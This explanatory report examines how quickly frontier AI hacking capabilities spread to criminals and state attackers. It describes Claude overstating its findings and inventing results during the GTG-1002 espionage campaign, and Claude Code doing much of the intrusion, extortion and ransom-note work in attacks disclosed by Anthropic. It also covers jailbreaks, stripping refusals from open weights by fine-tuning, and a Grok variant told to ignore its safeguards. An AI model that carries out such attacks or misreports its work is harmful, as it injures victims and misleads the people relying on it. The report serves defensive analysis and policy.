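# How quickly new frontier cyber capability reaches criminal and state attackers

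## What it takes for a cyber capability to reach an attacker

AI models have become much better at computer security work since 2023, including the work that attackers do: finding mistakes in software, using them to break in, and working through a network afterwards. A few companies build the most capable models and can decide who uses them, but criminals and foreign intelligence services eventually get comparable abilities. The length of that delay matters because it is the time defenders have to prepare. "Defenders" here means everyone who writes or runs the software under attack, from browser makers to hospitals.

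Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, calls this delay "preparation time" in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Defenders can use that time to find their own flaws with the new models, fix them and get the fixes installed, though installation is slow. The Record reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), told organisations in 2026 to prepare for a "patch wave", in which many updates arrive at once.

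Officials think the delay is short. In a June 2026 alert, the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, put the timeline at months, not years (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Australia's signals intelligence agency went further and considers it "no longer safe" to assume that hostile actors trail the frontier by many months (iTnews, 2026, *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*). Agencies that issue such warnings have reason to err on the early side.

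### Closed and open-weight models

A language model consists mostly of its *weights*, or parameters, a very large set of numbers adjusted during training. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. A *closed model* runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, but they never receive the weights. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. The most capable models in AISI's cyber tests, which began in 2023, have consistently been closed.

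The developer of a closed model can use many *safeguards*, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, screening requests and answers with separate programs (*classifiers*), monitoring accounts, banning users, admitting only customers whose identity it has checked, and, as a last resort, withdrawing the model. Nearly all of these depend on controlling access to the model, and a developer that publishes the weights permanently gives up that control. Refusal training remains in the downloaded model, but anyone who has the weights can usually remove it quickly and cheaply with further training, as AISI explained in 2025 in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

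Leaving harmful material out of the training data is a protection that survives publication better. In joint research with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, AISI found that such filtering resisted later malicious retraining more than ten times as well as defences that developers add after training. It is less clear how far developers could apply this to hacking, because attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. A developer can also take down its own download page, which slows the model's spread but does not affect existing copies.

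Closed models are also vulnerable. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that skilled attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of general-purpose inputs that bypassed the safeguards of two closed models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the company that runs a closed model can fix such a flaw for all users at once, which nobody can do for copies on private machines.

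Safeguards also hinder defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of release decisions, cites a July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators switched to a downloaded model after safeguards on hosted models blocked them from analyzing the attack material. Open weights also let a defender keep sensitive evidence in-house, and no supplier can change or switch off the model during an investigation.

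### Flaws, fixes and the gap between them

A *vulnerability* is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an *exploit* is working code that takes advantage of it. Suppose a firm sells appointment software to two thousand dental clinics, and its January version contains a flaw that lets strangers read patient files. In March a thief notices the flaw and writes an exploit that copies the files. The flaw is a *zero-day* because the firm doesn't know about it, and no clinic has a fix to install. On 10 June a customer reports the flaw, and the firm publishes a fix the same afternoon.

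From that afternoon the flaw is an *N-day*, meaning that it is public, a fix exists, and some number N of days has passed. The clinics remain vulnerable until they install the fix. Some install it overnight, but others wait until 10 September. For those, the *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed, is three months. During the gap, the fix helps attackers because it shows them where the flaw is.

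When software is developed in public, a fix may be visible before the update is ready, exposing the flaw before users can protect themselves. The research group Epoch AI tested a model on such fixes for the Firefox browser in October 2026 and lists the result in *Open-weight models*. NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* reports that the time between the announcement of a flaw and its first use by attackers had already shrunk to days by May 2025.

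To find a zero-day, an AI model has to search a whole program for an unknown flaw that may not be there. An attacker exploiting an N-day can work from a published fix, which gives a much better idea of where to look, so a model could be useful for N-days well before it can find zero-days. Defenders can protect themselves against N-days by installing updates faster, but against zero-days they depend on finding the flaw first or on other defences that limit the damage.

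### The stages of an intrusion

An exploit opens one door. A full intrusion takes longer, and security specialists divide it into stages. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, uses a standard catalogue with fourteen of them, which boil down to roughly five:

- Finding targets: the attacker learns who runs what, and where the weak points are.
- Getting in, through a software flaw or by tricking an employee into giving up a password.
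- Spreading from the first computer to more valuable ones, gathering passwords and permissions and trying not to set off alarms.
- Taking data, that is, copying it out of the network.
- The purpose of it all. An extortionist locks the victim's files or threatens to publish them, and demands money. A spy stays and keeps reading. Some state attackers only secure a foothold that they could use for sabotage later.

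Withers describes operations like this as "tactically fast but operationally slow". A single step can run at machine speed, but a sophisticated attack needs months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, so a model that excels at one stage is not enough to carry out a complete attack. In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that over the next two years AI would greatly help the least skilled attackers write deceptive emails and steal passwords, but would not help them spread through a network.

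Two later developments bear on that forecast. *Agent frameworks* are software that lets a language model plan, use tools and carry out many steps by itself, so a person no longer has to join the stages together. *Cyber ranges* are simulated networks on which testers can see how far a model gets through a whole attack. Ranges are easier to attack than real networks, and AISI notes that its own have lacked active defenders and penalties for setting off alerts.

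Anyone dating the spread of a cyber capability first needs to specify which capability they mean, because a model may match the frontier at finding flaws in code and still stall halfway through a cyber range exercise.

### Three dates and two lags

Each capability has three dates that should be kept separate. The *date of existence* is when a developer's model can first do the task. Outsiders seldom know this date because companies test models internally before release, so published comparisons count from release dates. The *date of access* is when a particular attacker could first obtain the capability by any route. The *date of first known use* is when the capability is first used in a real attack that someone detects and makes public.

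Attackers may be able to download a model before they can run it, so the date its weights are published may not be the date they gain access to its capabilities. Commey gives the example of Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model. Its developer, Moonshot, opened hosted access on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later, but recommended at least 64 specialised processors to run it. A well-funded agency could have used it almost at once. A lone criminal without such equipment would have gained little from the download until someone offered a smaller version or rented out the hardware.

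These dates give two intervals. The *capability lag* is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that performs as well on the same tests (four to seven months in AISI's July 2026 comparison). The *adoption lag* is the time between a model or tool becoming available and its first known use in a real attack. If a closed model comes out in January, an open-weight model matches it in July, and the open-weight model's first known use in an attack is in October, the capability lag is six months and the adoption lag is three. If a criminal had instead got the closed model to help with an attack in February, the adoption lag would be one month, and the capability lag would not have delayed him.

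Both numbers can mislead. Equal test scores do not guarantee equal usefulness in an attack. The first known use of a capability comes an unknown amount of time after its first actual use, and if an attacker is never caught, there is no date to record.

Adoption can also be very slow, even when criminals have a cheap tool and a motive to use it. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the underground forum Dread, divides fraud into six stages. AI came up early in the stages where fraudsters acquire skills and discuss techniques. In the two stages where they carry out the fraud and extract the money, AI was first mentioned 18 and 27 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it accounted for only 8 of more than 1,000 recorded events. Forum posts are an imperfect record of what fraudsters do, and the pattern may not hold for network intrusion.

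### The routes

The quickest way for an attacker to get a frontier capability is to misuse a hosted model. The attacker opens an account and passes the work off as legitimate, or uses a *jailbreak*, an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should stop. If the company sells access to the public, attackers can do this from release day, but the company may notice and cut them off at any time.

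Stolen or resold access leads to the same models through somebody else's account. A reseller stands between the developer and the real user, which makes checks on customers less effective and bans less painful. The NCSC reported in November 2026 that attackers were pairing agent frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. (An API is the connection through which other programs send requests to a hosted model.)

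An attacker can download an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and the developer cannot monitor its use. But the attacker must wait out the capability lag and supply the hardware to run the model. The attacker can then modify the model through *fine-tuning*, or further training, which can remove refusals or add skills. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer who distils a closed model into an open-weight one can shorten the capability lag for everyone who later downloads it.

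A few attackers have other options, such as building their own model or stealing a closed model's weights. Stealing a frontier model's weights would give them its full capabilities, with no lag behind the frontier and no monitoring. Withers reported in September 2025 that Anthropic, a leading American developer, had acknowledged that its systems were not yet hardened against a concerted effort by an advanced state.

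An attacker gains a capability through whichever route opens first. Commey writes the attacker's waiting time as *T* = min(*T*₁, *T*₂, …), where *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the waiting times on the individual routes. If the routes are independent and each has a constant chance of opening, their rates add up. For example, if two routes would open after one year and two years on average, their rates are 1 and 0.5 a year, together 1.5, so the attacker waits eight months on average. Closing the slower route completely would add only four months to that average. Real routes are not independent, since one strong open-weight release helps both attackers who download models and those who modify them, but the arithmetic shows why tightening a single route may delay attackers less than one would hope.

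### Criminals and state services

The NCSC's 2024 assessment sorted attackers by intent, skill and resources. It put highly capable states at the top, with other capable states, companies that sell hacking to governments, and organised crime groups below them. The rest were hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals and activists with little skill. The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change what these attackers want but will probably make them faster and more efficient.

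A leading state service has money, trained staff and time. It can work on a target for months without earning anything from it, and American agencies have concluded that Chinese state hackers keep access to US infrastructure networks for use in a future crisis. In May 2025 the NCSC expected only highly capable states to realise AI's full potential in advanced operations in the near term. Such a service can try every route to new capabilities at once, so it should gain access to them early. Its first *known* use may still come late, because it works to stay hidden. It may also hesitate to send its plans through a foreign company's servers.

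Ordinary cybercriminals work more like small businesses. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. It describes an economy with almost no research capacity of its own, in which most people rely on ready-made scripts and rented services. AI entered this economy piecemeal, with skilled members using it for routine coding and beginners finding it less useful than the scripts they already had. The study excludes states and organised crime groups, and it was published in March 2026, just before models with much stronger cyber skills appeared.

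Most criminals gain a new cyber capability only when somebody turns it into a product. *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) calls this "capability packaging" and predicts that few criminals will discover new flaws themselves, but many may buy a service that adapts published exploits for them. The product can take a long time to appear, but a service that works can reach many customers at once.

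The same difference determines whom an open-weight release helps most. In Commey's model, an attacker who would find a substitute at rate *λ* gains *q*·e^(−*λt*) from a release by time *t*, where *q* is the capability's value to the attacker. At the paper's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 a year, the gain after one year is 39% of *q*, because they would probably have found a substitute by then. An opportunist with no substitute gains all of *q*.

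Defenders may have a *head start*, a period in which they hold a capability that most attackers lack. Under Commey's condition, it helps only if they put protection in place before the attacker finds a substitute and before the model's public release. If that release comes after six months and defenders need six months on average to put protection in place, they succeed about 52% of the time against the sophisticated attackers above. If they need a year, the figure drops to 32%. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper on giving defenders early access, offers some reason to fear the slower case. According to the paper, even leading organisations with strong incentives to adopt such tools often do so later than attackers, because of bureaucracy and distrust of systems whose workings they cannot explain.

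## 2023 to mid-2025: AI as an attacker's assistant, and the removal of safeguards from downloaded models

State and criminal hackers began using chatbots within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. For about two and a half years, this early adoption mattered little because the models added little to what these attackers could already do. Several judgments from that period were right at the time but are now out of date.

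### The first state users

Microsoft and OpenAI published the first official accounts on 14 February 2024. Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (2024) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) describe five groups that had used OpenAI's models:

- Forest Blizzard, from Russian military intelligence, asked about satellite communications and radar imaging, which may have had to do with the war in Ukraine. It also wanted help with simple scripts.
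- Emerald Sleet, from North Korea, looked up think tanks and defence experts, and drafted text that it probably meant for *spear-phishing* (deceptive messages written for a particular target). It also asked about software flaws that were already public.
- Crimson Sandstorm, which Microsoft connects to Iran's Revolutionary Guard, generated phishing emails, including one that claimed to come from an international development agency. It asked for programming help too, and for ways to avoid detection on a computer it had broken into.
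- Charcoal Typhoon, from China, researched companies and security tools, wrote scripts and translated messages, probably to make contact with targets.
- Salmon Typhoon, also Chinese, mostly used the chatbot as a search engine and translator. When it asked for help with code that might be malicious, the model refused.

The companies closed the accounts. Microsoft concluded that these groups were treating AI as "another productivity tool", and in their joint research, Microsoft and OpenAI found no significant attack using the models they monitored. OpenAI said the activity was consistent with its earlier tests with outside experts, in which GPT-4 offered only "limited, incremental capabilities" beyond what attackers could get from public non-AI tools.

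Microsoft had started from servers and accounts that it already associated with known hackers, and passed the details to OpenAI. This method would miss a group that used unfamiliar infrastructure or ran a downloaded model on its own machines. Microsoft was tracking more than 300 groups, about 160 of them state actors, and it presented the five as a sample. The two accounts are therefore good evidence of what these groups tried, but they help little in estimating how many others were doing the same. They also show how late the public learns of such activity, since Salmon Typhoon had been experimenting throughout 2023.

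### Criminal chatbots

Criminals had their own AI products by mid-2023. The best known was WormGPT, which its seller advertised on a hacking forum as an alternative to ChatGPT for "all sorts of illegal stuff". A security company asked it to write an email that would trick an employee into paying a fake invoice, and found the result unsettlingly persuasive.

Krebs on Security (2023), a news site about cybercrime, interviewed the 23-year-old Portuguese programmer behind the service. He said it ran on GPT-J 6B, an open-weight model with six billion parameters, which was small even then. He conceded that only the data he had added distinguished it from other uncensored models or a jailbroken ChatGPT. By August he was blocking requests about ransomware and financial crime and hoped to market the service as "uncensored" rather than criminal. He was still promising forum members malware that antivirus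 programs would miss.

It was a small business. The seller claimed about 200 paying customers at 500 to 5,000 euros each, which would have brought in at least 100,000 euros. But *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists a price of 109 euros a month and puts the revenue at just over $28,000 in two months.

Lin and colleagues also searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums, and found 14 commercial AI services for criminals. They obtained nine, two as free samples and seven by paying. They paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

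Most of the services that worked were other companies' models offered under new names. BadGPT and XXXGPT passed requests to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and two others used older OpenAI models. FreedomGPT used a modified copy of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers examined 212 free and paid products and traced them to eight underlying models, and found that the makers abused OpenAI's models most often. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT did well at producing working malicious code that antivirus scanners failed to flag. The services also cost less than conventional malware.

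The WormGPT name stayed in use after the original product ended. In June 2025, CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reported on two later versions that the security company Cato Networks had bought access to and examined. One was Grok, the closed model from Elon Musk's xAI, with hidden instructions to ignore its safeguards. The other was based on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. A year's subscription to such tools cost around 550 euros. CyberScoop added that US intelligence agencies, OpenAI and Google still did not regard AI as a game changer for Russian, Chinese or Iranian state hackers, so the February 2024 finding still held sixteen months later.

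Forum members were unimpressed too. Hughes and colleagues, whose collection of underground posts covers the whole period, found many requests for free access to "Dark AI" but almost no reports of anyone succeeding with it, and no credible account of a language model discovering a new vulnerability. Interest in chatbots made for criminals fell from early 2024, as members turned to jailbreaking ordinary ones. By late 2024 jailbreaking had become frustrating as well, because a jailbreak usually stopped working after a few days or a week. Some members moved on to downloaded models, where a jailbreak works indefinitely because nobody updates the model, but they found these slower and much less capable.

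Hughes and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of claims about AI and crime, took this as compelling evidence that the safeguards on hosted models were holding beginners back. They acknowledge that people who have found a profitable method have reason not to post about it. The protection also depended on downloaded models staying much worse than hosted ones.

### How far behind the downloaded models were

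Epoch AI combines many tests into one general score and measures how long open-weight models took to match each score first reached by a closed model. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about 3.5 months, with a wide 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months.

The lag varied widely around this average. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and an open-weight model, DeepSeek-V2, caught up with it about 14 months later. In July 2024 Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, about a month after Claude's release. OpenAI's o1-mini put closed models ahead again that September. Epoch AI also counts an open-weight model as having caught up when its score is slightly lower but statistically indistinguishable, which shortens the measured lag a little.

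These figures measure general ability, and nobody had yet published a comparable series for hacking. When Epoch AI produced one in October 2026, it found a longer lag of six to seven months. Hardware added a further delay for people working at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card took a year or less to match the performance of earlier frontier models.

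### Why refusals come off

A developer trains a language model in stages. In the first and by far the largest, the model learns to predict enormous amounts of text and picks up most of what it knows about programming and security. In a later, much shorter stage, the developer adjusts the same parameters so that the model answers politely, follows instructions and declines certain requests.

The refusals are therefore a tendency spread across the same weights that hold everything else the model has learned, so a developer cannot lock them as a separate component. The knowledge needed to answer the refused requests is still there. Someone who has the weights can shift the tendency back by continuing the training with other examples. This takes little data or computing power because the model does not have to learn a new subject. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can inspect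 the customer's examples and screen the resulting model's answers, but it can do neither when the fine-tuning happens on someone else's computer.

*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) showed that fine-tuning with one processor and less than $200 could cut the refusal rate of the largest Llama 2 chat model to about 1% on two sets of harmful requests. Meta had invested heavily in safety training for these models. The fine-tuned model's scores on two general tests stayed about the same, and the results were similar for the smaller versions and for Mixtral.

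A refusal rate measures how often a model declines requests, not how well it can carry them out. An unrestricted Llama 2 would attempt almost anything, but in 2023 it was not capable enough to worry a competent network defender. The argument that open-weight releases were safe for this reason would stop holding as the models improved.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before August 2025, developers who released open weights usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Those rates don't show how a modified copy would behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe a harder test that OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model, gpt-oss. They used the company's best training methods to try to make the larger version as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with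 expert staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could modify such a model but not build one.

Removing the refusals was again easy. The refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained it on 264 *capture-the-flag* challenges, hacking-competition exercises in which the contestant breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. They kept the professional-level challenges and five small cyber ranges for the final test.

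This training achieved very little. The score on professional challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below that of o3, a closed OpenAI model from April 2025. On the cyber ranges, every model, including o3, scored zero unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI had placed o3 below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm.

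Wallace and colleagues also asked whether repeated attempts could make up for the model's lack of skill. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for an attacker searching a copy of a program for flaws, but would not be for one trying to stay unnoticed in a company's network.

Two details of the results are more useful than the scores for predicting future risk. The original gpt-oss had never refused anything in the cyber tests, so removing its refusals gave an attacker no advantage in those tests. Most of its failures also had little to do with hacking. It managed its time badly, mishandled its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon. Developers were working on those same weaknesses for ordinary commercial reasons, and fixing them could make a model better at hacking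 without anyone having trained it for harm.

The study is a limited guide to cyber risk. In cybersecurity it compared gpt-oss only with o3, so it cannot show whether gpt-oss was better at hacking than the open-weight models people could already download. It compared gpt-oss with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba only in biology, where the modified gpt-oss was generally the most capable by a small margin, but the other models had not received the same harmful training. The training exercises included no real zero-days, and the software connecting the model to its tools was basic. Other researchers had got better results by dividing the work among several agents. OpenAI was also testing a product it wanted to release, and the results contributed to its decision to release it.

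Wallace and colleagues warned against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of small additions could together reach a dangerous level. If progress continued at a similar pace, they wrote, even small open-weight models might reach "High". Their reassuring cyber result was soon outdated. By October 2026, Epoch AI was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, could write working exploits for the Firefox browser.

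### Safeguards that resist removal

A developer could try to make refusals harder to remove, or to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. Filtering the training data worked well in AISI's joint research, but partial filtering may achieve nothing. OpenAI had cut some of the biology data for gpt-oss by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without this cut.

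Work on making refusals harder to remove continued into 2026. *RefusalGuard* (2026) trained several small open-weight models on only ten harmful examples each. With ordinary fine-tuning, one model's refusal rate dropped below 30% and more than 70% of attacks on it succeeded. A larger model from another family did about as badly. Two existing protective methods reduced the damage, and the paper's own method, also called RefusalGuard, reduced it further.

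RefusalGuard, however, is a way of fine-tuning. It could help a company adapt a model without accidentally weakening its safeguards, but it is much less clear that it would stop an attacker, who can fine-tune the model the ordinary way. Wallace and colleagues still said that researchers needed to develop methods that prevent users from retraining a model for certain tasks.

This approach is also poorly suited to cybersecurity. Durable refusals only help if the model refuses in the first place, and gpt-oss refused none of the hacking exercises in OpenAI's tests. If a developer made it permanently refuse such tasks, defenders couldn't use it for them either.

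### The official forecasts

The NCSC published its first forecast of AI's effect on cyberattacks on 24 January 2024, three weeks before the Microsoft and OpenAI accounts. It rated how much AI would help three classes of attacker over the next two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, were "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

| Task | Highly capable states | Other capable states, firms selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled criminals, hackers-for-hire, activists |
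|---|---|---|---|
| Finding targets | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceptive messages and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate |
| Spreading through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Taking data | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC expected attackers to improve existing methods, and thought more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. The five state groups' requests fit this forecast well, since they were for background research, persuasive text and help with scripts. The NCSC also predicted that capable criminals would sell AI tools to anyone willing to pay. Through mid-2025, much of what they sold was chatbots developed by others. The NCSC stated its main assumption, that no breakthrough in transformative AI would occur in the period, and named malware and zero-day exploits as the areas a breakthrough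 would affect.

In its second forecast, of 7 May 2025, NCSC said attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research vulnerabilities and develop exploits, and that this would probably become the most important use of AI in cyberattacks by 2027. It expected skilled criminals to get around the safeguards on available models and sell the result as a service, which would help beginners "from a low base". It saw only a remote chance that every defender would have AI tools by 2027, so it expected a growing divide between organisations that kept up and a larger number that did not.

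The agency judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely before 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. In British intelligence assessments, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%, so the agency allowed for a substantial chance that it was wrong. It also warned that technical surprise was likely. People did stay involved, but their share of the work shrank much sooner than the forecast suggested. Between August and November 2025, Anthropic disclosed extortion and espionage campaigns that attackers had run through Claude Code, its programming agent.

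## August to November 2025: the extortion and espionage campaigns run through Claude Code

Claude Code is an agent for programmers. The user types a request in ordinary language, such as a description of a bug. The tool reads and edits the relevant files, runs commands on the user's computer, checks the results and tries again if something went wrong. The program runs on the user's machine, but the model behind it, Claude, is closed.

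Anthropic offered a limited preview of Claude Code from 24 February 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025). In its announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, the company said the tool had completed tasks in one pass that would normally take a person 45 minutes or more. Anthropic made it generally available on 22 May, when it also launched a new generation of models at an event that Willison covered in *Live blog* (2025). Anthropic said the stronger of the new models could work continuously for several hours, and one customer had left it to work unattended on a programming job for seven hours.

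Breaking into a network involves the same routine of running a command, reading the output and correcting mistakes. In OpenAI's worst-case test, gpt-oss had been bad at keeping that up for hours.

In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, described how attackers' habits changed over the year. In March 2025 they were still copying and pasting from chat windows to build malware or deceptive emails. With Claude Code, they began to produce scripts faster. By September, one group was using Claude Code to carry out most steps of an intrusion.

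### An extortionist with at least 17 victims

In August 2025 Anthropic described an attacker who had used Claude Code to steal data from organisations in several countries and demand money to keep it private. The *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) labels the attacker GTG-2002 and counts at least 17 organisations that the campaign may have affected, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. A defence contractor and a financial institution also lost data. Gizmodo reported that the operation lasted more than three months, and that Klein said the attacker appeared to be one person outside the United States.

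Claude Code worked on every stage. To find targets, it scanned thousands of the gateways employees use to log in to work networks remotely and sorted the results by country and type of equipment. During the break-ins, it identified the most important machines, collected passwords and advised on spreading further. It also wrote malicious programs disguised as ordinary software and proposed new ways to hide them when early attempts failed.

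Then it copied out the data and organised it for sale or blackmail. The data included patient records, bank details, American social security numbers and export-controlled defence documents. The attacker threatened to publish the data instead of locking the victims' files, as conventional ransomware attackers do.

Claude Code helped set each ransom by analysing the victim's stolen financial records. It also wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's finances, number of employees and industry regulations. The notes appeared on the victims' computers at start-up. Demands generally ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, occasionally more, with a deadline of two or three days. The model also drew up other ways to make money from each victim's data, such as selling it to criminals or extorting the people named in it. Gizmodo reported that it was unclear how many victims paid.

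The attacker in the extortion campaign gave the model standing instructions about preferred methods. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic's November report on the later espionage campaign, describes people as still "very much in the loop" in the extortion campaign. Within the attacker's instructions, however, the model decided how to get into a network, which data to take and how to word the threats. The ransom note and business plan that Anthropic printed are simulations by its own staff, so outsiders cannot judge the quality of the originals.

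Anthropic's analysts found the attacker through what the company called ad hoc threat hunting, meaning they searched for suspicious activity rather than relying on a standing alarm. They banned the accounts, passed technical details to partners and the authorities, and began building a classifier for this kind of activity. By then the attacker had reached most or all of the 17 organisations.

Claude's help with spreading through networks came within the two years for which the NCSC had forecast almost none.

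### Other cases in the August report

A seller in Britain, GTG-5004, used Claude to write *ransomware*, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and sold it on criminal forums. The basic program cost $400, a kit with a control panel $800, and a tool for hiding programs from antivirus software $1,200. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Anthropic's shorter account of the August cases, described the seller as having only basic coding skills. Anthropic concluded that the seller could not have written or repaired the encryption and concealment without Claude. It banned the account and added checks for malware that users upload, modify or generate, but it did not report how many people had bought the ransomware or whether anyone had used it.

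WormGPT's customers still had to turn a chatbot's answers into an attack, but GTG-5004 did that work with the model's help and sold the result. Its buyers therefore needed neither an AI account nor any skill in getting around safeguards. Banning GTG-5004's account would not take back what it had already delivered. The business began advertising in January 2025, before Claude Code existed.

Another case gives a rare measurement of how quickly model-written malware can spread beyond its author. A Russian-speaking developer who knew Windows well but relied heavily on Claude for programming was making malware disguised as video-call and cryptocurrency software. Samples appeared on VirusTotal, a site that checks uploaded files against antivirus programs, within two hours of Claude generating the code. The uploads came from Russia, Britain and Ukraine. Anthropic took them as a sign of possible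 attacks, although a developer may also upload malware to test it.

The August report also covered a Chinese attacker who had used Claude for nine months against Vietnamese targets. The attacker appears to have broken into large telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural management systems, and used Claude for advice, programming and analysis in 12 of the 14 stages in the American non-profit MITRE's standard catalogue of attack methods. To have lasted nine months by August 2025, the campaign must have begun by November 2024, three months before the Claude Code preview. Anthropic also found this campaign by actively searching for misuse, so its automatic safeguards had apparently failed to stop a capable intruder for most of a year.

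Automatic checks did better against a North Korean group that opened four accounts on 22 October 2024. The checks closed two accounts before the group sent any requests, and the group abandoned the other two. The group was easy to recognise because it used internet addresses and domains that other companies had already connected to North Korea. Most of the remaining cases concern fraud, including North Koreans who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large American companies.

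### The espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, an alert from one of Anthropic's detection systems led the company to discover a much larger operation. Anthropic published its findings on 13 November and attributed the campaign, with high confidence, to GTG-1002, its label for a group working for the Chinese state. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Some early coverage, including CyberScoop's, misreported the number of targets as the number of breaches.

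*The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), the House Committee on Homeland Security's record of a December hearing, provides more detail. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified under oath that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity. Over the following ten days, staff traced and banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The group had used a large network of accounts and routed its traffic through infrastructure that hid its origin.

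The espionage group, GTG-1002, had built its own agent framework around Claude Code. An operator entered a target, and the framework assigned tasks to several instances of Claude, collected the results and tracked each attack's progress. Claude did much of the work with open-source programs that security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers. In both campaigns the attackers falsely presented their work as legitimate security testing, and GTG-1002 also split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own.

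Anthropic divided the campaign into six phases:

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and started the framework |
| Exploring | Mapped the targets' systems and looked for weak points, at several organisations in parallel | Reviewed the findings |
| Getting in | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the move to an actual break-in |
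| Spreading | Collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems | Reviewed them and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases, copied data and sorted it by intelligence value | Decided what to take out and keep |
| Documenting | Wrote a running record of the whole operation | Apparently passed lasting access to other teams |

A language model does not by itself remember earlier sessions. With the written record, operators could pause an attack and resume it days later, and a new operator could take over without reconstructing what had happened.

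Anthropic also reported that Claude typically took one to four hours to find a flaw, exploit it and explore the systems behind it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. Extracting and analysing a database typically took Claude two to six hours and the operator five to twenty minutes.

Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators therefore had to check every claimed success, which Graham testified limited their effectiveness. Anthropic regarded the problem as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Most of the attempted intrusions failed, though Anthropic did not say how many of the failures were related to Claude's mistakes.

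### What "80 to 90%" measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and the figure soon became the best-known fact about the case. Anthropic based the estimate on the pace of the operation, the number of requests and the patterns of activity, but did not publish the calculation.

Other numbers from the company are broadly compatible with it. In the two examples with typical times, the operator accounts for roughly 3 to 5% of the total time if one pairs the short times together and the long times together. Klein told CyberScoop that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people, and Graham described it as the work of ten people under one human operator. These are the company's own judgments from the same investigation, so their agreement is not independent support.

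The estimate covers only tactical work during the attacks, so it also leaves out the work people did beforehand to build the framework. They had to write the software, set up servers and connect Claude to the other tools. Klein called the framework the hardest part of the whole system.

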